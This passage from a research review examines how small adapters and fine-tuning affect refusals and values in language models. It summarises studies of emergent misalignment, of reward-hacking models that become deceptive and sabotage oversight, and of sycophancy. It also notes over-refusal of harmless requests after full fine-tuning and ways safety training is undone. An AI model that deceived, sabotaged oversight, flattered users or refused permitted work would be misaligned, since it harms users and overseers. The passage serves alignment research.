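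This is a single small model, and it differs from the reasoning models in both size and training. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found the opposite result in larger models. They trained ordinary instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion weights on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. Their learning rate for full fine-tuning was one tenth of the rate for LoRA.

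| Model and training | Unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Conversation (1–10) | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 40.05% | 7.65 | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 6.64 | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7.80% | 7.64 | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 18.30% | 7.43 | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 6.06 | 9.3% | 32.6% |
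| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 0.45% | 7.31 | 53.5% | 45.6% |

With LoRA, both models kept nearly all their abilities, including conversation, which is close to what Xue and Mirzasoleiman mean by following instructions. LoRA's advantage therefore doesn't seem limited to reasoning models. Full fine-tuning also did considerable damage at the lower learning rate, so the shared rate can't explain the whole safety tax.

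Llama's MMLU score after full fine-tuning supports the over-refusal explanation. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Llama scored 9.3%, which means it often gave no valid answer. When Mou and colleagues read the answers of models trained this way, they found frequent refusals of harmless requests. Neither their study nor Xue and Mirzasoleiman's reports how often the LoRA models refused harmless requests that sound harmful. The adapters may therefore have caused some over-refusal too.

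Rank had only a slight effect in Mou's experiments, and the effect didn't match the theory's prediction. Very large ranks weakened the safety gains, and very small ranks did more damage to general performance. The 14-billion-weight model did best at rank 16. Rank 1 can be enough to teach refusals, but it isn't always the best choice.

Mou and colleagues conclude that LoRA does less damage because it puts safety in a separate subspace that doesn't interfere with other abilities. They compared the main input directions of each update with those of the original matrix, and the similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

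However, they normally compared only the top eight directions of each. A large weight matrix responds to thousands of directions, so an update can be perpendicular to the top eight and still interfere with many of the others. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.016, so a low value is unremarkable. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also found less overlap for LoRA, though the difference was sometimes slight. Reducing the overlap further did not consistently improve reasoning.

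### Attention heads that matter for safety

Other researchers have found that refusals depend heavily on a few attention heads. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, report that a single head has a large effect on refusals in Llama-2-7b-chat. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found that safety in four chat models relied on a small subset of heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers. They made models more resistant to jailbreaks by randomly switching heads off during safety training, which spread the behavior over more heads.

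This doesn't contradict the transplant study. Disabling a component shows whether the model needs it, while copying it from one model to the other shows whether training changed it in a way that matters. A head that recognizes harmful requests may be essential yet work equally well in both models, in which case copying it restores nothing.

Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence that the function of safety heads comes partly from pretraining. They found overlapping safety heads in models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and they conclude that these heads mainly extract features from the prompt.

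### Attention recognizes harm, MLPs produce the refusal

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, tested this division of labor in 18 pairs of pretrained and instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 27 billion weights. To measure recognition, they trained a linear classifier on each layer's output to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. To measure how much a layer promotes refusal, they converted the residual stream into scores z for possible next tokens and computed

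R = log Σ exp(z of refusal tokens) − log Σ exp(z of compliance tokens)

before and after the layer added its output. They then subtracted the average change in R for harmless prompts from the average change for harmful ones. A layer that pushes every request toward refusal equally therefore scores zero.

The classifiers worked better on attention outputs than on MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. They worked about as well before instruction tuning as after it. By contrast, the MLPs' contribution to refusal grew in all 18 pairs, while attention's grew in only 12. The MLPs contributed more than attention in every instruction-tuned model.

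The larger size of the MLPs is less of a concern here than in the transplant study. In six Qwen models with reasoning switched off, the median contribution to R, measured where the answer begins, was 13.94 for the MLPs and −1.47 for attention. On balance, attention pushed slightly against refusing, whereas it should have made a smaller contribution toward refusing if size were the only difference.

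Weng and colleagues also tested whether the two steps are connected. They ran the model on harmless prompts but replaced the outputs of some attention layers with those from a harmful prompt. This raised Qwen3-8B's refusals from 11 to 39 out of 100 harmless prompts. When they also restored the original outputs of a few later MLP layers, refusals fell back to 14. In Gemma4-12B, refusals rose from 14 to 58, then fell to 16 when the MLP outputs were restored. So the attention layers' signal caused refusals largely through later MLPs. The connection was much weaker in Qwen3.5-9B, where restoring the MLP outputs removed less than a fifth of the effect on R.

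In this study, the MLPs contributed to refusal mostly in late layers. After instruction tuning, the last quarter of the network provided a median of 64% of their positive contribution, up from 23% before. However, the measure favors late layers because it registers a push toward refusal only once that push affects the scores of particular words, which generally happens near the end of the network. The result may therefore be compatible with the evidence for middle layers, since an adapter there could start a change that the late MLPs turn into words.

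The comparison of models before and after training is also imperfect, because the two usually received prompts in different formats. When both models in a pair received the same input, the MLPs' contribution still grew in all six pairs tested, but its distribution over the layers varied.

Later fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when it isn't aimed at harmful requests. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025), an adapter meant to make a model more truthful also made it refuse less, and the attention heads linked to refusal became less active. Such training may therefore disrupt how a model recognizes harm as well as how it responds to it.

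If attention can already detect harm, an adapter that adds refusals needs to change it very little. That would explain why Xue and Mirzasoleiman gained almost nothing by adding attention adapters to MLP adapters. An attention-only adapter might still work if it used V and O to write a "decline" direction that the frozen MLPs in later layers act on.

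## Can a small adapter change a model's values?

A single rank-1 adapter can make a model give harmful answers about subjects its training data never covered, even though the model handles plainly harmful requests much as before. In practice this is a change of values, though how often it shows depends on the task and even on the prompt format. The adapter seems mostly to strengthen a pattern of behavior that the model learned in pretraining, rather than create a new one.

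### Telling values from tone

A change in a model's values should affect what it chooses or recommends. If an adapter makes a model speak warmly about honesty but the model still praises a user's hopeless business plan, only its tone has changed. A change in values should also hold up in situations unlike the training data, with differently worded prompts, and when a user pushes the model to behave otherwise.

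Few experiments check all of this. Most studies of emergent misalignment use eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues, who discovered the effect in 2025 by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. One question is what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer normally counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 out of 100 for coherence. The coherence threshold is there so that nonsense from a damaged model isn't mistaken for bad values.

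### Risky financial advice and a rank-1 adapter

*An Emergent Mirage* trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Training alternated between risky and safe answers over three phases, with some runs starting on risky answers and others on safe ones. Some runs used a single rank-1 adapter, which has fewer than 19,000 parameters whichever matrix it modifies. Others used rank-32 adapters on all the target modules. Every 25 steps, the model answered each of Betley's eight questions 50 times.

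Misaligned answers rose sharply after the model trained on risky advice, with both the rank-1 and rank-32 adapters. The rank-1 adapter had few parameters, but its α of 256 gave it a multiplier α/r of 256, compared with 2 for the rank-32 adapters.

After training on about 40 examples of safe advice, most of the model's misaligned answers were gone, and a second round of training on risky advice didn't bring them back. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When the answers were matched in length, risky advice could misalign the model again.

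The researchers conclude that the rapid recovery was largely an artifact of answer length. But after they matched the lengths, the model still recovered soon after safe training began, and the clearer change is that the recovery no longer lasted. They tested a single model and give the rates only in charts. They don't explain how length had this effect. The model may have learned to write long, careful answers and kept doing so when the risky examples returned. Whatever the reason, a comparison of good and bad training data can be misleading if the two also differ in length or format.

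### Values can change while refusals stay the same

The same team ran StrongREJECT, a test of whether a model helps with harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of the misalignment that Betley's questions had revealed.

Experiments at OpenAI also distinguish a change in values from a loss of refusals. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 incorrect answers in each of several subjects, such as health, law and car maintenance. They repeated this on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Both versions became broadly misaligned to a similar degree, so emergent misalignment can't simply be the loss of trained refusals.

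*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) measured how training on code moved Qwen2.5-32B's activations along a refusal direction. Secure code moved the instruction-tuned model further away from refusal than insecure code did (5.3 units compared with 2.4), yet only insecure code made it misaligned. Rank-1 adapters can add refusals or cause emergent misalignment, but the two effects don't have to come from the same change in the model.

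### The change spreads across subjects more than across tasks

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested how far the change generalizes across subjects and tasks in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026). They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing a text and summarizing one). For each of the 12 combinations, they trained rank-32 adapters on 4,100 harmful answers, modifying all seven matrices in each block, and then tested the model on all 12.

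The subject of the training data had little effect on misalignment. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the average rate of misaligned answers was 46.1% after training on medicine, 45.5% on sports and 47.9% on finance. The task had a much larger effect. The average was 62.7% for tutoring, 52.3% for advice, 46.7% for critiques and 24.2% for summaries. Misalignment was also usually highest when the test used the same task as the training data.

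This is partly because tasks differ in how much room they leave for a harmful answer. A question about a risky investment leaves more room for bad advice than a request for a faithful summary of a math passage. Prompts that a judge model rated as leaving more room for a coherent harmful answer did produce more misalignment. Still, a model with thoroughly bad values should give harmful answers in any task that allows them, and these models did so unevenly.

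The rate of misaligned answers also varies with the prompt format. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, adapters trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time with a plain-text format and 2.1% of the time in a separate run with the model's normal chat format.

Training on good answers generalized more widely in Askin's study. Data from almost any of the 12 combinations brought misalignment close to zero, even when it involved a different task from the harmful data. The experiment didn't test whether harmful data could then misalign the models again.

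### Depth affects the spread more than rank does

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found a fairly regular relationship between bad behavior on the training subject and on other subjects. They trained five models on unsafe advice or on sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. If p_in is the rate of the behavior on the training subject and p_out is the rate on another subject, then roughly

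Φ⁻¹(p_out) = a + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The constants a and β depend on the pair of subjects. The steeper the slope β, the faster the behavior rises on other subjects as the model learns it on the training subject.

Rank barely affected the slope. For unsafe advice in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slopes for adapters and full fine-tuning differed by at most 0.13. Layer depth had a larger effect. Training only the first three layers on bad medical advice gave a slope of 0.63 for do-it-yourself advice, compared with 0.37 for training only the last three.

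For example, if a is −1 in both cases, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 90% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself answers 42% of the time with the steeper slope and 30% with the shallower one. But at 10% unsafe medical answers, the figures would be 4% and 7%, respectively. Training late layers therefore limits the spread only once the model has learned the behavior well, as Mukherjee and colleagues also report.

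The researchers don't know why depth matters. Steering vectors produced the most unsafe behavior when added to the middle layers, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth, so where steering works best isn't a good guide to how training there will generalize. Sycophancy, by contrast, spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers the researchers trained.

### When a smaller adapter spreads more misalignment

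Drake and Eberstadt found a case in which the training method mattered a great deal. These are the rates of misaligned answers from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, with one training run for each entry:

| Training data | Rank-32 adapters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.75% | 0.12% |
| Bad medical advice | 25.1% | 22.1% |
| Good medical advice | 0.25% | 1.00% |

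Training on bad medical advice caused broad misalignment with both adapters and full fine-tuning, but training on insecure code did so only with adapters. In four further runs on the code, misalignment averaged 3.41% with adapters and 0.34% with full fine-tuning, although one of the four adapter runs showed no effect.

Smaller adapters made the model worse. The rate was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to a small adapter's lack of capacity to learn the many ways of writing insecure code. It can lower the loss more easily by making the model generally malicious, since a malicious assistant would sometimes write such code. A larger adapter can learn the narrow skill instead.

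This would explain why rank mattered so little when Mukherjee and colleagues trained on openly harmful advice. But the evidence is thin. The comparison of ranks uses one training run per rank, and the rank-64 adapters always reached a lower training loss than the rank-1 adapters, so rank isn't the only difference between them. In the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment from insecure code was about 2% or less at every rank.

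### Attention or MLPs?

No published experiment seems to have trained attention-only and MLP-only adapters on the same data and compared how much they changed a model's values. Mukherjee and colleagues compared whole layers, and most other studies of emergent misalignment put adapters on both attention and MLP components. The closest test of adapter placement is Xue and Mirzasoleiman's work on refusals, which had no attention-only adapters.

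Some indirect evidence comes from Falcon Mamba 7B, one of Mukherjee's five models, which has no attention layers. Unsafe behavior spread between subjects in this model in roughly the same pattern as in the transformers. A model therefore doesn't need attention for narrow training to have broad effects, although a transformer may still rely on it.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that it does, at least in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained three misaligned versions on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and looked for the attention heads that contributed most to a misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads, out of 368 candidates, were the same in all three versions. The team then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model:

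| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing five random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers stayed coherent, so the drop isn't a sign of general damage. The test used only nine prompts, but the drops in the financial and sports versions are large enough to be convincing.

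The experiment shows that much of the misaligned behavior passes through a few heads, but not which adapters caused it. The adapters covered the MLPs as well as attention, and a head's output can change just because an earlier MLP adapter changed its input. Replacing that output removes this change along with any caused by the attention adapters. The results therefore don't show that an attention-only adapter would produce the misalignment.

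### Harmless training data can carry bad values

Askin and colleagues also studied subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's traits from apparently unrelated data. They used a misaligned model as the teacher and the original aligned model as the student. The student trained on harmless prompts in one of three ways. After filtering out misaligned answers from the teacher, they got these results for Qwen3-14B:

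| How the student learned | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| By copying the teacher's answers | 27.1% |
| By matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | 39.7% |
| By writing its own answers, with the teacher scoring each token | 38.9% |
| The teacher itself | 49.8% |

In the third method, the student's training included no text from the teacher. Removing misaligned answers from the student's own text before each update did not change the final rate.

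The harmful disposition came from the teacher, not the text. In one test, a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring scored answers from a model misaligned on sports summaries. The student then gave misaligned answers to 61.5% of medical tutoring questions. When the two models switched roles, the figure was 5.0%.

An adapter can change a model's values even when a careful reader would find nothing wrong with its training text. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time before training. Training it to match misaligned teachers' token probabilities on correct, human-written math solutions raised this to 21.8%. Using answers to a broader range of prompts instead raised it to 71.5%.

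Subliminal learning may work partly because the teacher and the student start from the same weights. Training the student to match the teacher's outputs on any subject then tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved.

### Training good character with adapters

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used rank-64 adapters to give models a lasting character on purpose. They trained three models with 4 to 8 billion weights to adopt each of 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving, misaligned and "flourishing", which tells hard truths and puts humanity's well-being first. The training had three steps:

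1. The researchers wrote about ten statements in the first person for each character, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease".
2. Another model answered prompts in that character, and the student learned to prefer those answers to its own.
3. The student wrote 12,000 reflections on its character and conversations with itself, then trained on them.

To measure preferences without asking about them, the team told the model to answer an ordinary request while adopting one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without saying which. A judge model then identified the trait from the answer. The team used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits. Training on the loving character raised the average correlation between the three models' rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. The models also became less likely to choose opposing traits, although the written statements described only the desired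 ones.

The trained characters persisted under some pressure. When users told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, a classifier still recognized these characters more reliably than characters set by a system prompt. In another test, the trained model continued a conversation in which the original model had written the first answer. For Llama, the classifier scored 0.79 out of a possible 1 after the second training step and 0.95 after the third.

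But these tests mostly measure a model's manner of speaking. A classifier can recognize a poetic character by its metaphors, regardless of the character's values, and a preference for sounding supportive doesn't show what a model will do when support conflicts with honesty. Maiya and colleagues say the training changes manner more than content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, Llama refused in every character they show, each time in a different voice.

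The misaligned character gives better evidence of changed content. It lowered scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, by 8 to 19 points in the three models. Some of this drop may come from direct practice, because the training data included subtly wrong answers to general questions. Although the flourishing character was trained to present itself as truthful, it did not clearly improve TruthfulQA scores in any model and lowered Qwen's from 54.7% to 47.9%.

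### Persona directions

A persona is a consistent pattern of behavior that you can describe in a few words, such as "malicious" or "sycophantic". Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for personas inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data and identified ten of its 2.1 million directions that most strongly controlled misalignment.

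The strongest was a "toxic persona" direction. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed the bad behavior. The direction was more active in every emergently misaligned model examined. When o3-mini, a reasoning model, was trained with reinforcement learning to give bad answers, it sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

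Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly misaligned. About 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code, though *An Emergent Mirage* gives reason to ask whether such a recovery would last.

Anthropic's persona vector method is a simpler way to find such directions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a written description of a trait. It produces answers with and without the trait and takes the difference between their average activations, much as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. The resulting steering vector can strengthen or weaken the trait.

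Drake and Eberstadt built a persona vector this way in Qwen2.5-32B without using any emergently misaligned model. Adding it to the ordinary instruction-tuned model raised its rate of misaligned answers to 11.5%. They also took a direction from models misaligned by insecure code and added it to models that shared only their pretraining. Those models gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% when a random direction was added. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction cut the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%.

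### New values or an existing persona?

One could say that the adapter installs new values, or that it selects a persona the model already contains. Several findings favor selection:

- Drake and Eberstadt could tell misaligned answers from aligned ones along their direction even in the pretrained model, ranking a pair correctly about 89% of the time.
- OpenAI produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, which provides very little information from which to build a new set of values.
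- In inoculation, the training prompt itself calls for the bad behavior, so the model has less reason to change its general character. This reduced misalignment from insecure code in Qwen2.5-32B from 4.75% to zero.

But adapters don't seem to switch on a single evil persona. After correcting for directions that vary a lot in general, Drake and Eberstadt found a similarity of 0.27 between the misalignment directions from insecure code and bad medical advice, and at most 0.12 between the other pairs of datasets. Removing one direction left almost half of the misaligned answers. The direction from the code-trained models had no effect on the ordinary instruction-tuned model, even at a strength where the persona vector worked well. Training on each dataset may bring out a somewhat different mixture of existing tendencies, and may also add something new.

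Another of their results is weaker evidence against selection than it looks. When they steered a model away from the misalignment direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%. The steering may have caused training to shift the weights further toward the persona to fit the data, and that extra shift remained once the steering stopped. Anthropic's method for preventing unwanted traits does the opposite by adding the persona vector during training, so that fitting the data doesn't require shifting the weights toward it.

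Askin's artificial experiments suggest that selection doesn't require anything like a character. The team pretrained a small model on meaningless sequences with two valid ways to answer each task, and arbitrarily labeled one misaligned. They then trained the model to answer only in the other, aligned way. Ten training steps on misaligned answers to one task in one domain changed its answers to the same task in all five domains.

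In a second version with more domains and tasks, the pretraining data affected how far the change spread. For the hardest task, misaligned answers outside the training domain and task rose from about 7% to 15% as their share of the pretraining data rose from 32.5% to 100%. The spread hardly changed for the easiest task.

On balance, selection explains emergent misalignment better, as long as it can include strengthening several learned tendencies at once. The evidence doesn't rule out that an adapter could install values the model has never encountered, because no experiment here tested this. Even the artificial models had seen many of the "misaligned" answers in pretraining. A direct test would leave those answers out of pretraining, then compare adapters of different ranks to see whether a small one could still teach a disposition that generalizes.

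## Does the success of small adapters show that alignment training is shallow?

The success of small adapters shows that a pretrained model needs little extra information to start refusing requests or to take on a different character. It doesn't show that alignment training, meaning what developers do after pretraining to make a model helpful and safe, changes the model only superficially or that its effects are easy to undo. Some of those effects look shallow, but the evidence comes mostly from other experiments, and "shallow" means different things across them.

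### Four meanings of depth

| What "depth" refers to | Alignment is shallow if |
|---|---|
| Output positions | Training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer |
| Network layers | Training mainly changes the last few layers |
| Number of directions | The change uses only a few independent directions |
| Resistance to later change | A little further training undoes it |

A model's alignment can be shallow in one sense and deep in another. For example, its first word might determine whether it refuses, while computing that word takes all of its layers. A rank-1 adapter's success is direct evidence only about how few directions are enough to change a behavior, and alignment training may normally use far more.

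### What the superficial alignment hypothesis claims

Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in their 2023 paper *LIMA*, after training a model to follow instructions with only 1,000 examples. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities during pre-training, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" when it talks to people.

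The hypothesis is about where a model's abilities come from, not how easily someone could remove its alignment. A person could accept the hypothesis and still expect safety training to last.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) sorts the evidence for the hypothesis into three kinds: developers can adapt a pretrained model with a few examples, by training a few weights, or with only a well-written prompt. Small adapters are evidence of the second kind. Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, which would be odd if the model only had to learn a format.

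### The first few tokens of an answer

The best-known evidence that alignment training is shallow concerns output positions. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared pretrained models with their safety-trained versions on harmful answers to 330 requests. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the KL divergence between the two versions' predictions, a measure of how much they differ, was much larger in the first few tokens than later on.

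The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

where h₁ is the answer's first token. If training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 500 times less likely, even if nothing else changes. Training also gives the model little reason to change the rest. People rarely write examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

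Qi and colleagues also started pretrained models' answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". This reduced the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. These models had learned in pretraining how to continue a refusal.

However, the pretrained models didn't have to distinguish requests to refuse from requests to answer, because the researchers supplied the phrase themselves and used only harmful requests. A safety-trained model has to make that distinction before it generates its first token. Weng and colleagues' experiments suggest that attention layers detect harm and later MLPs turn that signal into a refusal, so a change to a few tokens may depend on a great deal of processing. The measurement may also exaggerate the contrast somewhat, since any two models' predictions tend to be more similar later in a text.

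A model's activations can also contain information that its output doesn't show. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and examining the activations there. The further into the answer the marker was inserted, the more easily a linear classifier could tell harmful text from harmless text. The two were much harder to tell apart at the answer's own tokens. A model may therefore continue a harmful answer even though its activations contain information about the harm.

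### Is the change confined to the last layers?

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme form of shallowness, in which training changes only the network's last layer. They froze every block of a pretrained model and trained an adjustment to the output matrix, which converts the final vector into a score for each possible next token. The adjustment can change which words the model chooses but not how any block processes the text. They call whatever the adjustment can learn "superficial knowledge".

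To avoid teaching the model anything that alignment had not, they trained the adjustment to reproduce the token probabilities of the matching chat model. These are the results for Llama 2:

| Model | Math problems solved | Toxicity score | Answers with the worst harm rating | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, pretrained | 3.7% | 0.77 | 66% | 34% |
| 7B, new output matrix | 14.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 66% |
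| 7B, chat model | 23.0% | 0.00 | 0% | 68% |
| 13B, pretrained | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| 13B, new output matrix | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
| 13B, chat model | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |

Models with the new output matrix matched the chat models on safety and toxicity but achieved only 53% and 62% of the chat models' gains in mathematics. The smaller model also nearly matched its chat version on truthfulness, but the larger one did not. In one bakery problem, the model with the new matrix showed its work like the chat model and priced each item correctly, but then added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694.

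One result in the same study counts against the idea that a few examples are enough. The *LIMA* examples may teach a model to be helpful, but they did not teach the 7B model to refuse. Training on them raised the share of its answers with the worst harm rating from 66% to 84%.

The safety result comes from a test on harmful requests from AdvBench, so it can't reveal over-refusal. The final vector has also passed through all of the model's blocks. If a single matrix can use that vector to determine which requests to refuse, the earlier layers have already identified them.

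An adjustment that is shallow, in the sense that it changes few layers, can still involve many parameters. Based on its published dimensions, the output matrix of Llama-2-7B has 131 million weights, about 50 times as many as a rank-1 adapter on all seven matrices in every block.

Results for the last layers differ under supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on sample answers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. In the largest model, the similarity between the two versions' activations stayed above 0.98 (out of 1) for the first 56 of 64 layers, then dropped to about 0.94 at the end. The attention weights also changed most in the last layers. The team did not measure changes to the MLP weights.

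Adapters worked best away from the output, which suggests that fine-tuning isn't confined to the layers near it. Researchers divided each model's layers into five groups and trained adapters on different groups, keeping the number of adapter parameters nearly constant. In OLMo2-7B, adapters on one of the middle groups solved 37.5% of the GSM8K math problems, while adapters on every layer solved 28%. The advantage was about 3 points in the 13B and 32B models. In the 1B model, adapters on only the last fifth of the layers solved 13.5%, compared with 19% for adapters on every layer.

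So the layers that change most aren't necessarily the ones that most need to change. Activations in late layers reflect changes in all earlier layers as well as their own, so we would expect the largest differences there even if training changed every layer equally. Zhao and colleagues also swapped groups of layers between the two versions, but the typical effects they reported were only 0.001 to 0.003, too small to show much about which layers need to change.

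Their study covers supervised fine-tuning and mostly mathematics, so it doesn't conflict with Chen's safety result. It may be possible to produce refusals from the final vector while better arithmetic requires changes earlier in the network. If so, the behaviors grouped under "alignment" depend on layers at different depths.

### How many directions does alignment training change?

Full fine-tuning changes many more directions in a model's weights than it needs to teach refusal. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments, rank-1 adapters were enough, but full fine-tuning changed dozens of directions in most layers. Some of the extra directions may do nothing useful, while others may damage unrelated abilities or provide several routes to the same refusal.

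Researchers have also counted the components a finished model relies on. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites one study in which 5% of neurons had over 90% of the causal effect on safety, and another in which changing a single neuron was enough to bypass the safeguards. These results suggest that safety can depend on very few components. They don't show how many components training changed, since a neuron can become essential because of changes to the layers around it.

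### Do models drift back toward pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to pull them back toward the behavior they learned in pretraining. They treat a model as a way to compress data, because better predictions allow a text to be encoded in fewer bits. When new training disturbs a model that has learned from a pretraining dataset D₁ and an alignment dataset D₂, the theory predicts roughly

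|D₁| × Δ₁ = |D₂| × Δ₂

where |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the change in how well the model fits it. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large, the fit to the alignment data should change 10,000 times as much.

But the theorem describes a model that learns from all the data together, while developers train on one dataset after another, so the most recent data can have an influence far out of proportion to its size.

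In one experiment, the team saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained earlier checkpoints on later ones' answers and later checkpoints on earlier ones' answers. Training on the earlier checkpoints' answers had a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. But the two directions used different answers as targets, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

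In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, either safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models that had seen more good examples started out better but got worse faster, and ended up worse than the others. The decline slowed over time. Larger models, and those with more pretraining, declined faster at first.

This fits elasticity, but larger models may just learn faster from any data. Ji and colleagues report that larger models responded more strongly to positive data too. The bad examples also teach bad behavior directly, so a decline isn't necessarily a return to pretrained behavior. Further training on neutral data would have better tested whether models revert on their own.

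The amount of reversion depends on the content of the new data as well as its quantity. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that the examples that cause the most reversion are those with large gradients, where the target answer is very different from what the aligned model would have written. A model's resistance to reversion is therefore hard to express as a single number.

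### How much information does the model lack?

Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the superficial alignment hypothesis in terms of program length. They define the complexity of a task T for a model θ as

C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks that require a very long program without a pretrained model need only a short program with one. The program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed examples for further training, or the weights of an adapter. The program's length doesn't include standard software libraries or the computation needed to find the program.

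Any program that works gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible one, which nobody can calculate. A 4,358-bit program, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. None of the three pretrained models tested scored above 29.6% on its own. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations.

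The shortest useful programs contained prompts, longer ones contained training examples, and the longest contained adapters. Adapters are therefore a rather inefficient way to measure what a model lacks. Even a rank-1 adapter on every matrix of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 42 million bits at 16 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues' 13-parameter adapter was far smaller, but it was added to a model that had already been through post-training, the stage that includes instruction and alignment training.

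Post-training makes a large difference by this measure. For the pretrained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, GSM8K scores kept improving until programs reached about 6 gigabytes. For post-trained models, scores hardly improved once programs exceeded about 10,000 bits. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training shortens the program needed to reach it. Part of the effect may be specific to these benchmarks, because the models' post-training included GSM8K's training data.

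These results support the claim that abilities come mostly from pretraining. They provide less support for the claim that alignment teaches only formats, since the restated hypothesis leaves that claim out. The experiments also don't cover refusals or values. A short program may still have deep effects in the other senses, because a 500-byte prompt can change the activations in every layer and every word of the answer.

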